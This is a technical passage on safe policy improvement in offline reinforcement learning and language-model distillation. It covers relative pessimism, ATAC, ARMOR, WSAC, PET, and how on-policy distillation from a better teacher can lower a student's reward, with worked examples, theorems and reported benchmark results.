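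The proof assumes a table of values and, for simplicity, a record that contains every action in every recorded state, but neither assumption holds for a language model. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound on values to neural networks, using a theory that treats a network as nearly linear during training, but they don't extend the safe-improvement theorem. That theorem also uses a baseline reconstructed from the record's frequencies, which may differ from the true baseline.

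In the gridworld from the previous section, with C_r and C_T set to 1, getting the slack down to 0.1 without counting predicted improvement would take about 256 million visits to each state, so this bound is no more usable than SPIBB's.

CQL's practical results are much better than that. On a benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, CQL scored 91.1 at controlling a simulated walking robot after training on a mix of random and expert behaviour. The best alternative scored 2.7. The gains were small when a single policy had produced all the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* varied the share of random data in such mixtures and found that CQL got worse as the share grew, as one would expect from a penalty that pulls the policy towards the most common behaviour in the data.

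### The lowest return or the lowest gain

A low estimate of a policy's value doesn't settle whether the policy beats the baseline, because the baseline's value may be uncertain too. Suppose the record is consistent with two environments, one in which most prompts are hard and one in which most are easy. The learner can choose between the reference policy, here the baseline, and two others:

| Policy | Return if most are hard | Return if most are easy | Lowest return | Lowest gain over reference |
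|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Improved | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.05 |

*Absolute pessimism* maximises the lowest plausible return, so it picks the steady policy. If most prompts turn out to be easy, the developer has replaced a policy that scores 0.90 with one that scores 0.40. *Relative pessimism* maximises the lowest plausible gain over the reference, so it picks the improved policy. Petrik and colleagues' earlier work on robust improvement also uses relative pessimism.

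Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that neither criterion is better in general, because they define different goals. A developer who needs the highest guaranteed score should indeed choose the steady policy. But for staying above a baseline, relative pessimism is the right criterion, and the proof that it works is short. Let 𝓜 be the set of environments consistent with the data, Π the class of policies the learner can choose from, and

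$$g(\pi)=\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

the lowest plausible gain. If π̂ is the policy in Π with the highest g, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ g(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ g(\pi_{\text{ref}})=0$$

The first inequality holds if the true environment is in 𝓜, since a minimum over the set can't exceed the value at any member. The second holds if the reference is in Π, since π̂ has the highest g of any policy there. And g(π_ref) is zero because the reference gains nothing over itself in any environment.

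The proof doesn't depend on how much data there is or who collected it. Less data leaves more environments in 𝓜, which can shrink the guaranteed gain but can't make it negative.

Both conditions matter. If the learner in the example wrongly rules out the easy environment, the steady policy appears to guarantee a gain of 0.10 but may lose 0.50. If the reference isn't in Π, the guaranteed minimum gain falls from zero to a negative number that depends on how well the student can approximate the reference.

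The learner also has to search for both the best policy and the worst environment. If it stops at a policy whose g is 0.02 below the maximum, it loses at most 0.02 relative to the reference. Failing to find the worst environment is more dangerous, because the computed gain is then too high and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the true gain.

### ATAC: a game between a policy and a critic

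ATAC, an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues, applies relative pessimism to value functions instead of whole environments. Its reference is π_b, the policy that collected the data. The algorithm is a game between two players. The *actor* is the new policy, and the *critic* is a value function f chosen to represent a plausible way in which the actor could be worse than π_b.

The game depends on a version of the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped:

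$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where Q(s, π) is the average of Q over the new policy's actions. The earlier version used the baseline's advantages in the states the new policy visits, which a fixed record may not contain. This one averages over recorded states, but it needs the new policy's action values, and those are unknown. ATAC replaces them with the critic's pessimistic guess.

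Let L(π, f) be the right-hand side with f in place of Q^π. Let E(π, f) be the average squared amount by which f violates the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Then:

1. For a given actor π, the critic is the function f that minimises L(π, f) + βE(π, f).
2. The actor is the policy that maximises L under the critic's response to it.

The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how closely the critic must fit the recorded rewards and transitions, so a *smaller* β means more pessimism. At β = 0 the critic does not have to fit the rewards at all, and the safest policy for the actor is one that imitates π_b.

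The true value function Q^π always satisfies the rule, so its E is zero. If it is among the candidates, the critic's minimum is at most L(π, Q^π), so L under the critic's choice is no higher than the true gain. L is zero for π_b whichever candidate the critic chooses. By the argument from the previous section, the resulting policy is therefore no worse than π_b for every β ≥ 0.

With N recorded steps there is also sampling error, and the permitted shortfall is of the order of

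$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}$$

plus a term for imperfect training of the actor. Here d measures the size of the classes of policies and value functions. The shortfall disappears with more data as long as β grows more slowly than N. To compete with the best policy that the data cover, and not just with π_b, β has to grow like N^(2/3). The error then shrinks only with the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times the data.

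CQL has no such range of safe settings. Cheng and colleagues show that without its data-fitting term, CQL gives every action in a recorded state the same value, so the resulting policy is arbitrary. They attribute the difference to the order in which the methods search. ATAC looks for a policy that does well against its worst critic, while CQL first looks for a pessimistic value function and then derives the policy from it.

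The safe range suggests tuning β by starting at 0 and raising it until performance drops. This involves running the policies in the environment, and the reported results depend on such tests. For each dataset, Cheng and colleagues trained with several values of β and ten random seeds, then chose β by how well the policies performed there.

With β chosen this way, the median final policy beat the data-collecting policy on 14 of 16 datasets from simulated robots. It did worse than the data-collecting policy on all eight datasets from human demonstrations or imitations of them. In one task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, the score fell from 207.8 to 53.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' behaviour depended on more than the current state, so no policy in the learner's class could represent it.

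They also scored every policy saved during training, for all settings of β, by its gain over the data-collecting policy divided by that policy's return. A score of 0 means no change and −1 means that the whole return is gone. Some of the results:

| Dataset | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-quality policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Walker, mixed training history | −1.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
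| Hopper, medium and expert | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Hammer, expert | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pen, human | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

The median was below zero on 13 of the 24 datasets. Even for the walker with mixed data, where the typical policy did several times better than the one that collected the data, 30% of policies lost nearly all of the original performance. Cheng and colleagues call the results "quite remarkable" because they include unfinished training and bad settings. They also state that, outside the human datasets, at least 60% of policies kept 80% of the original performance wherever most policies didn't improve, but the share in their table is about 40% for the hammer task.

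This is all consistent with the theorem, which covers a random mixture of all the policies from training and assumes near-perfect optimisation. But a developer who can't test policies can't tell whether training has produced one of the good ones.

A comparison of relative and absolute pessimism, using almost the same code for both, gives better evidence for relative pessimism itself. On data from medium and expert hopping robots, the relative version had a median final score of 111.9. The absolute version's median was 46.5, below the 64.7 of the policy that collected the data. The absolute version did better on a few of the human datasets.

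### ARMOR: any reference policy

ATAC compares policies on recorded states, so its reference can only be the policy that visited those states. ARMOR, Bhardwaj and colleagues' algorithm, can use any reference policy because its adversary is a learned simulator of the environment. The learner and the reference both run inside the simulator, including in states that were never recorded.

The candidate simulators are those whose fit to the data is within a margin α of the best fit. (This α is unrelated to CQL's.) The theorem requires α to be at least c·log(|𝓜|/δ), where |𝓜| is the number of simulators in the class, so that the true environment is among the candidates with probability 1 − δ. The constant c is unspecified, so a developer has to guess it and should guess high, since any larger margin is also safe.

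This matters for learning from a teacher, because the record may contain the teacher's solutions while the reference is still the student's own starting policy. In the previous section, adding 980 successful solutions that opened with 20² − 3² misled a rule that scored openings by their average outcome. ARMOR would instead score the student's whole policy, which includes the student's own unreliable continuation after that opening. If the teacher's solutions give little evidence about whether such continuations succeed, they will fail in some candidate simulator, and switching to that opening won't look safe.

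The experimenters trained a correction that they added to the reference's action, so that the learner could reproduce the reference exactly with a correction of zero. A developer could do the same with a language model by adding learned corrections to a frozen baseline's token scores.

In 12 of the 14 tests described earlier, the reference performed better than anything ARMOR learned without it. When given the reference, ARMOR therefore probably relied on it heavily where the data was of little use.

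It is less clear that the adversarial simulator was responsible for ARMOR's good results. In a separate benchmark, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the simulator's adversarial training, which also removed the guarantee. Scores hardly changed on many datasets. For a hopping robot with medium-quality data, the score went from 101.4 to 100.4. On more varied data from the same robot, scores fell from 97.1 to 82.7 and became much less stable. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the critics, which were still adversarial, provided enough pessimism. They also warn that the guarantee fails if training doesn't find a strong enough adversary, and with neural networks nobody can check that it has.

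### WSAC: adding safety costs

A policy can earn more reward by taking more risks. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a second score, the *cost*, for events such as leaving a safe zone. Their algorithm, WSAC, has one critic that looks for the lowest plausible gain in reward and another that looks for the highest plausible increase in cost. The actor maximises

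$$\text{lowest gain in reward}-\lambda\,\max(0,\ \text{highest increase in cost})$$

The penalty is one-sided, so being safer than the reference doesn't make up for a policy's lost reward.

The reference again scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. Its gain in reward must then be at least λ times its increase in cost. If the gain can't exceed 1, the cost can rise by at most 1/λ, which is 0.01 when λ = 100.

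The same idea could protect individual skills. If a developer counts wrong answers to easy sums as a cost, the student can't give up more than one percentage point of accuracy on sums for better results elsewhere. This calculation assumes unlimited data. Having only N samples adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and if the reference isn't the policy that collected the data, the data must cover the reference's behavior well.

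Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 1. It was the only one of seven methods to stay below the limit on all four. Its average cost was 0.51, against 1.20 for plain imitation of the data, and its average reward was 0.41, against 0.42. On two tasks, though, its reward was only about half that of imitation, 0.13 against 0.26 and 0.07 against 0.13. The theorem guarantees no loss of reward relative to the data-collecting policy, so if imitation is a fair stand-in for that policy, the neural version did not meet the guarantee on those two tasks.

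### Relative pessimism in language-model training

In plain text generation the next state is always known, so candidate environments differ only in their rewards. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. A student trained to score well on a reward model tends to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. This is another form of the error described at the start of this section.

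Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply relative pessimism to this problem. Their method, PET, works with *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. PET retrains the reward model r to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n})-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

where V_r is the average score under r and 𝓛(r) is the error in predicting the human comparisons. Retraining lowers the scores of the responses that r itself would select, relative to those of a reference model, unless the human comparisons support them. No separate training of an actor is necessary, because picking the highest-scoring response is already the best strategy of this kind for the current r.

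They tested PET on summarisation with models of one billion parameters. A larger model judged how often the summaries were better than human ones. With 64 samples per prompt, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling from 32.0% to 39.2%. They also trained students with PPO, with and without the usual KL penalty for drifting from the reference:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
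|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the student, while training on PET's reward model worked well even though the student moved far from the reference. PET's result of 40.8% was only slightly above the standard method's 40.2%, so in this experiment pessimism replaced the KL penalty well but barely improved on it.

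PET's theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall below any best-of-n policy that the data cover, but it gives no separate guarantee relative to the reference. The proof that relative pessimism is safe doesn't directly apply to PET, because PET first selects a reward model and then derives the policy from it, the same order of searches as in CQL.

The theorem allows neural networks, but it assumes that the true reward is among the functions the network can represent and that training finds the exact minimum. Nobody can verify either for a real model. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5, a coverage coefficient of 1 and the logarithmic term optimistically set to 1, keeping the shortfall below 1 would take about 750 million human comparisons. The 40.8% came from PPO, which the theorem doesn't cover.

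## How imitating a better teacher can lower reward

A training step that moves a student towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward, even when the teacher is much better and the step is very small. On-policy distillation checks no answers and uses neither a statistical test nor a pessimistic estimate. It therefore relies on something like the plausible assumption that a student moved a tenth of the way towards the teacher gains about a tenth of the teacher's lead.

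### A step towards the worst answer

Suppose the task is a single choice among three answers, which earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student mostly gives the answer that earns 0.5. The teacher almost never gives that answer, and gives each of the other two more often than the student does.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Teacher margin | After a reverse-KL step | After mixing in 10% of the teacher |
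|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | −4.32 | 0.637 | 0.676 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | +0.67 | 0.280 | 0.219 |
| **Expected reward** | | 0.425 | 0.605 | | 0.402 | 0.443 |

The reverse-KL column shows a *natural-gradient* step of size 0.1. This is an idealised training update used in theory, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. If the student has a separate parameter for each answer, a step of size η on the reverse KL multiplies the student's probability of each answer by (teacher/student)^η, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

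The step takes 11 percentage points from the mediocre answer, and about 70% of that goes to the bad one. The teacher favours the excellent answer by a factor of 12 and the bad one by about 2, but the logarithm shrinks this difference. The bad answer also starts four times as likely as the excellent one, so a similar multiplier adds more probability to it.

Agrawal and colleagues give the general condition. For a single choice with reward r and teacher margin m, the change in expected reward is

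$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(r(a),\,m(a)\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

A small step therefore raises reward if the covariance is positive, meaning that the student's better answers tend to have larger margins. The teacher's own score doesn't appear in the formula. In the example, the covariance is −0.228, which predicts a loss of 0.023 for a step of 0.1, as in the table. Agrawal and colleagues use a similar example, with a teacher at 0.325 and a student at 0.275, to prove that the loss can occur even when the teacher leads the student by a fixed amount.

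The drop in reward here is temporary if training continues. With repeated steps of the same size, expected reward falls to about 0.376 after three or four steps, passes its starting level at the ninth, and approaches the teacher's 0.605. This recovery assumes that the student can match the teacher exactly. A student may remain below the baseline if it is too small to do so or if its developer stops training early.

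The covariance condition also shows what an ideal teacher looks like. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) calls a teacher *reward-consistent* if distilling from it updates the student in the same direction as the gradient of the student's expected reward. One way to build such a teacher is to multiply the student's probability of each action by an exponential of that action's advantage, then rescale. Margins then rise with advantages, so the covariance cannot be negative. In the example, using the plain exponential of the advantage gives a teacher that scores 0.480, well below the original teacher's 0.605, but a reverse-KL step of 0.1 towards it raises the student's score to 0.431.

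### Why forward KL behaves differently

The condition generalizes to a family of divergences, each defined by a function f. Let u be the teacher's probability for an answer divided by the student's. The change in reward is −η times the covariance of the reward with f(u) − u f′(u).

For forward KL, f(u) = u log u, and the expression reduces to −u. The covariance of reward with u is the teacher's expected reward minus the student's, so a forward-KL step raises expected reward by η times that difference. To first order, the step mixes the two policies, as in the last column of the table. A step on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some methods use as a compromise between forward and reverse KL, can lower expected reward even when the teacher is better. In the example, a step of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.0009.

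This is the reasoning behind DistIL, a method by Agrawal and colleagues. The student writes a solution, and the teacher is the same model with feedback in its prompt, such as an error log or a correct solution. DistIL minimises the forward cross-entropy between the two, which differs from forward KL only by a quantity that the student can't affect. Their Proposition 4 guarantees that a small natural-gradient step raises expected reward by η times the teacher's lead, on two conditions:

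- The distribution of states stays fixed.
- The student can represent a small move in the teacher's direction.

A policy with a separate parameter for every state and action satisfies the second condition exactly. The first condition is a serious restriction for text, because every token changes what comes next.

### Mixing can fail over two steps

Suppose a problem has a hard route and an easy route. The teacher always succeeds on the hard route, and the student succeeds there 10% of the time. Both succeed on the easy route half the time. The teacher takes the hard route in 90% of attempts and the student in 10%, so the teacher scores 0.95 on average and the student 0.46.

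Now mix the two policies separately at each step, giving the teacher a share η. The new student takes the hard route with probability 0.1 + 0.8η and succeeds there with probability 0.1 + 0.9η, so its expected reward is

$$(0.1+0.8\eta)(0.1+0.9\eta)+0.5\,(0.9-0.8\eta)=0.46-0.23\,\eta+0.72\,\eta^2$$

Expected reward falls before it rises, reaching a minimum of about 0.442 at a share of 16% and returning to 0.46 only at 32%. The student starts choosing the hard route before it has learned to finish it. The same kind of problem arises with the squares opening for 17 × 23, which the teacher could finish and the student couldn't.

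Sabbaghi and colleagues prove the general result in part (i) of their Theorem 5.1. They consider the best small update under a limit on how far the student may move, and show that forward-KL distillation turns the student's policy S into (S + ηT)/(1 + η) in each state, where T is the teacher. If A^S is the advantage under the student's own policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S^{+}}\big[A^S(s,a)\big]=\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\big[A^S(s,a)\big]$$

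where S⁺ is the updated student. The left-hand side is the quantity that the performance difference lemma adds up over a solution. Its sign depends on the teacher's average advantage *for the student*, which can be negative even if the teacher is better overall. At the start of the two-route problem it is −0.32. On the hard route it is +0.90, but the student gets there only 10% of the time. The total is −0.32 + 0.1 × 0.90 = −0.23, the slope in the formula above.

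This result is consistent with Proposition 4, which also concerns small forward-KL steps towards a better teacher, because Agrawal and colleagues' proof treats a complete response as one action, while the student here mixes in the teacher separately at each step. If the student instead copied the teacher's whole solution 10% of the time and wrote its own otherwise, it would earn 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.509. Half of its attempts at the hard route would then come from the teacher, so it would succeed on 55% of them. With separate mixing at each step, it succeeds on only 19% and earns 0.444.

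DistIL trains token by token on text the student wrote, so for anything longer than one step, Sabbaghi and colleagues' analysis describes its basic update better than Proposition 4 does. That update mixes a little of the teacher's policy into the student's, much as Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration does, but it doesn't first check that the teacher's average advantage is positive.

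### Credit for earlier decisions

DistIL also differs from most distillation methods by accounting for how each token affects which states come later. The usual gradient only adjusts each token to match the teacher in the current state. DistIL adds a term that makes an early token less likely if it leads to text on which the student and teacher disagree.

Agrawal and colleagues justify this in their Proposition 3 with a two-step problem. The first action is a, b or c, only b earns a reward, and the student and teacher both start by choosing evenly among the three. They agree completely after b or c, but after a the student cannot reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The usual gradient does not change the probabilities of the first action, so the student's expected reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient lowers the probability of a to 1/5, which raises both the probability of b and the expected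 reward to 2/5.

The extra term helps in this example, but whether it helps depends on which action is rewarded. The teacher itself earns only 1/3. If a were the rewarded action, the full gradient would lower the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5, while the usual gradient would leave it unchanged. The term steers the student away from disagreement with the teacher, whether or not that disagreement lowers the reward.

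In the two-route problem they partly coincide, because disagreement is greatest on the hard route. The extra term makes the student slower to adopt that route, which improves the initial slope from −0.23 to about −0.17, but expected reward still falls.

DistIL nevertheless worked well in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B for five hours on science questions, using the model's own correct solutions as feedback:

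| Method | Average over four sciences |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5 |
| GRPO, the better of two versions | 71.1 |
| SDPO, which distils with reverse KL | 73.0 |
| DistIL | 76.1 |

They also trained on very hard mathematics problems, with correct solutions as feedback. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B rose from 50.3 to 55.3 with DistIL and fell to 49.6 with SDPO. Removing the extra term from DistIL made results on materials science worse and less stable, so the term seems useful in practice. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, though, so they don't show whether every update was an improvement.

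### Adding a reward term

An obvious remedy is to train on the verifier's rewards at the same time, as KDRL does. Sabbaghi and colleagues show in their Lemma 5.4 that the combination can still lower expected reward. If λ is the weight on forward-KL distillation, the initial slope is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\big[A^S(s_t,a)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\big[A^S(s_t,a)\big]\Big]$$

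The reward term contributes squared advantages, which cannot be negative, but the distillation term can be negative enough to outweigh them. In the two-route problem the slope is 0.248 − 0.23λ, so training raises reward as long as λ is below about 1.08.

In their own counterexample, a smaller λ is enough to lower reward. A student avoids a difficult route that it can't manage and nearly always succeeds on a safe one. The teacher prefers the difficult route and nearly always succeeds on both. Suppose "nearly always" means 95%. The student then scores 0.905 and the teacher 0.95, and the slope is 0.086 − 0.765λ, so any λ above about 0.11 lowers expected reward. At 99%, the limit is about 0.02. The limit is low because a reliable student makes few mistakes for the reward term to correct, while the teacher still strongly prefers the difficult route.

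So for any weight λ, there is some task on which the combination does harm. In both examples a small enough λ is still safe, but the developer would need to know the advantages to find it.

### How often a teacher's suggestion helps

These examples prove that harm is possible, but not that it is common. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a real student model, Qwen3-1.7B. They took 512 of its solutions to problems from a mathematics dataset and replaced one token in each with the token the teacher ranked highest. The student then finished the solution without the teacher. They chose the position either at random or where student and teacher disagreed most. One teacher was a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the other was the student given extra information, such as a correct solution.

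| Teacher | Position | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Random | 6.9% | 8.0% | 85.1% |
| Larger model | Greatest disagreement | 9.6% | 9.8% | 80.6% |
| Student with extra information | Random | 8.6% | 8.0% | 83.4% |
| Student with extra information | Greatest disagreement | 9.0% | 9.6% | 81.4% |

At the points of greatest disagreement, the larger teacher fixed about 49 solutions and broke about 50, so it had no detectable net effect. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the teacher, since rewriting the rest of a solution can itself change the answer. Sabbaghi and colleagues report no control in which the student restarts from its own token.

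Yet full distillation from the same larger model raised the student's score on held-out problems from 56.6% to 73.2%, probably because training also teaches the student how to continue after the teacher's tokens, which a single replacement can't do. In the two-route problem, this corresponds to getting past the dip. Distillation from the student with a reference solution lowered the score slightly, to 55.2%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's programming score on MultiPL-E also fell, from 55.9% to 53.3%, when it learned from itself in this way.

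Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured the teacher's guidance in much more detail. For each question they sampled 200 solutions from the student, found the points where solutions branched, and ran between 45,000 and 200,000 further attempts to estimate the chance of success after each likely token. From these estimates they calculated two quantities at every branching point:

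- The *teacher advantage* is the average success rate if the teacher picks the next token, minus the average if the student picks it. The student finishes the solution either way, so this is the quantity in Theorem 5.1, restricted to tokens with enough samples.
- The *gradient alignment score* is the cosine of the angle between the reverse-KL distillation update and the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. It runs from −1 to +1.

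The experiments paired each of two students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight teachers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average alignment was only about +0.03. Between 50% and 53% of branching points had a positive score, depending on the teacher. The scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.8, but much of that spread is unavoidable, because where the student has only two serious options, the two updates must either agree or point in opposite directions.

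High accuracy doesn't ensure that a teacher will steer the student towards success. With a correct solution in its prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 88.9% to 98.3%, but as a teacher for the same model without the solution, it pointed towards success at only 51.5% of branching points. A larger teacher wasn't necessarily better either. For the 0.6B student, the 14B teacher had an average alignment of 0.016, compared with 0.047 when the teacher was the 0.6B model itself with a correct solution in its prompt, though the margins of error are about 0.02.

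The clearest pattern was that teachers helped more when the student was on its way to a wrong answer:

| Student and test | Teacher advantage, correct solutions | Teacher advantage, incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, BoolQ | +0.002 | +0.008 |
| 1.7B, BoolQ | −0.002 | +0.011 |
| 0.6B, MMLU | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| 1.7B, MMLU | +0.001 | +0.010 |

An advantage of 0.01 at one token is tiny, but such advantages can add up over a long solution, which may be how distillation works even though much of the teacher's guidance is bad. On correct solutions, the guidance has almost nothing to improve, and on BoolQ its average effect on the larger student was harmful.

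The size of a disagreement poorly predicted its usefulness. Its correlation with alignment was below 0.05 in every setting, which fits the single-token experiment, where larger disagreements produced both more rescues and more failures. Armandpour and colleagues also calculated that ignoring every token with negative alignment would raise the useful signal at least tenfold while keeping about half the tokens. Removing all the negative scores necessarily raises the average, so this figure is an upper bound for selective methods, and reaching it would require knowing the success rates in advance.

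A rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence that the teacher's advice was good, because scores can rise without a teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the teacher's margins with a constant. With a value of −0.5 for every selected token, Qwen3-1.7B improved steadily on the 2024 AIME. With +0.2, its output became garbled within 40 training steps.

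### Guarantees near the teacher

Some results do guarantee improvement from imitation, but they apply once the student is close to the teacher, not when it leaves the baseline. Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *TV-Regulated OPD*, prove one for a single state. They measure closeness by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let Δ_T be the teacher's average advantage for the student in that state, and A_max the largest advantage of any action, ignoring signs. If Δ_T is positive, every policy π that satisfies

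$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\,T)\ <\ \frac{\Delta_T}{2A_{\max}}$$

also has a positive average advantage there.

In the three-answer example, Δ_T is 0.18 and A_max is 0.575, so the guarantee covers policies within 0.157 of the teacher, but the student starts 0.74 away. A mixture of the two would have to be about 79% teacher for the guarantee to apply, although even a small share of the teacher raises expected reward. At the first step of the two-route problem, Δ_T is negative, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Xiao and colleagues state that their result doesn't guarantee the return of a whole solution, because a change in one state affects which states come next.

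The training method TV-OPD keeps only the sign of each teacher margin and multiplies all the signs by a shared factor, which shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. This prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating. In one batch of ordinary distillation, the largest 1% of margins made up 41% of the total squared size. Over six mathematics tests, TV-OPD averaged 54.6% with a small model and 68.5% with a larger one, compared with 54.0% and 67.0% for ordinary distillation. It also kept its gains better late in training. But updates with bounded margins can still lower expected reward. In the three-answer example, a natural-gradient step of 0.1 using only the signs lowers it from 0.425 to 0.413.

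Agrawal and colleagues prove a guarantee for the end of training, using an idealised version of DistIL. After n rounds, the student's shortfall below the teacher is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2HC}{2}}\left(\frac{2C_0}{n}\right)^{1/4}+\frac{\mu HC}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2C_0}{n}}$$

The symbols are:

- H is the length of a solution.
- C is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for an action to the student's at any point in training, and C₀ is the largest KL divergence between them in any state at the start.
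- σ² measures how much the value of the teacher's actions varies, and is zero for a teacher that always acts the same way.
- μ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards.

So the student eventually approaches the teacher's score, even if some early updates lower its reward. Progress may be slow, because halving the first term takes sixteen times as many rounds. C can also be enormous, since a single token that the teacher favors and the student almost never uses is enough to raise it.

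Real teachers make mistakes, and the student may be able to learn from one without copying them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that there is a good expert π*, but the student has access only to a noisy version,

$$\pi_{\text{noisy}}(a\mid s)=(1-q)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+q\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

where q is the noise rate and ν the distribution of errors. The aim is to match the clean expert.

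Learning from a fixed set of the noisy expert's solutions can require an amount of data that grows like (1 − q)^−(H+2). With 5% noise (q = 0.05) and solutions of a thousand tokens (H = 1,000), this factor is about 2 × 10²². Almost every solution of that length contains an error, and after an error the text no longer shows what the clean expert would do from a good position. If the student instead writes the text and asks the noisy expert for a next token at each point, an error spoils only that one suggestion, and the number of rounds needed grows no faster than H².

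That result assumes that the student knows q and ν, which is unrealistic. Sriraman and colleagues remove this assumption for an expert that always has one correct action. Their result holds if q is at most α, no single error has a probability above ρ under ν, and α(1 + ρ) is below 1. These conditions ensure that the correct action is always more likely than any particular error. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on the length of the solution.

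In one experiment, the teacher was a small Gemma model that sampled so randomly that it solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An even smaller student trained on this teacher by ordinary distillation also scored 0%. With one version of the proposed method, in which the student writes its most likely solution instead of a random one, the student learned to solve some of the problems.

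The guarantee is relative to the clean expert, not the baseline. If the expert scores 0.95 and the student ends within 0.05 of it, the student scores at least 0.90, above a baseline of 0.83. The guarantee requires that the student can represent the clean expert's policy. The student may still fall below 0.83 during training, so the guarantee doesn't protect a developer who stops early.

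## One-sided clipping of teacher signals

Most of the loss in the three-answer example comes from the mediocre answer's large negative margin, because that answer is slightly better than the student's average. One remedy is to ignore negative margins, so that the teacher can raise a token's probability but never lower it. *OPOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method that combines several specialist teachers.

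Researchers call this clipping, but they also use the word for quite different operations, one of which removes many of the updates that OPOD keeps.

### Four operations called clipping

OPOD replaces the teacher margin m_t with its positive part:

$$c_t=\max(0,\ m_t)$$

One-sided clipping removes every update in which the teacher would lower a token's probability, so the teacher no longer affects a token once the student gives it at least as much probability as the teacher does. Zhao and colleagues argue that a student can be better than its teacher in some places, and that ordinary distillation would pull it back toward the teacher there.

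HACPO, the method by which Zhang and colleagues pool answers between models, clips the per-token importance ratio. For an answer y of |y| tokens that another model wrote, this is

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{writer}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|},\qquad s\ \to\ \mathrm{clip}(s,\ 1-\delta,\ 1)$$

with δ usually 0.2. Answers outside this range contribute no gradient. The lower limit removes answers that are very unlike what the learner would write. The upper limit removes answers that the learner already finds more likely than their writer did, so the ratio can never increase the weight of another model's answer. HACPO is one-sided only in this sense. The verifier still decides the direction of each update, and training still pushes wrong answers down.

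He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DTDD*, test a clamp that works on both sides. For each of the student's 16 most likely next tokens v, they multiply the margin by the student's probability and limit the result:

$$A_v=p(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\qquad A_v\ \to\ \min\{b,\ \max\{-b,\ A_v\}\}$$

Here p is the student's distribution (rescaled to those 16 tokens when it multiplies the margin) and q is the teacher's. The clamp reduces large signals but never removes them or changes their sign.

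The last kind of clipping belongs to on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher is the same model with a reference solution in its prompt. OPSD minimises forward KL, which is a sum over the vocabulary, and caps each term of the sum at a small constant κ:

$$\sum_v \min\Big(q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\ \kappa\Big)$$

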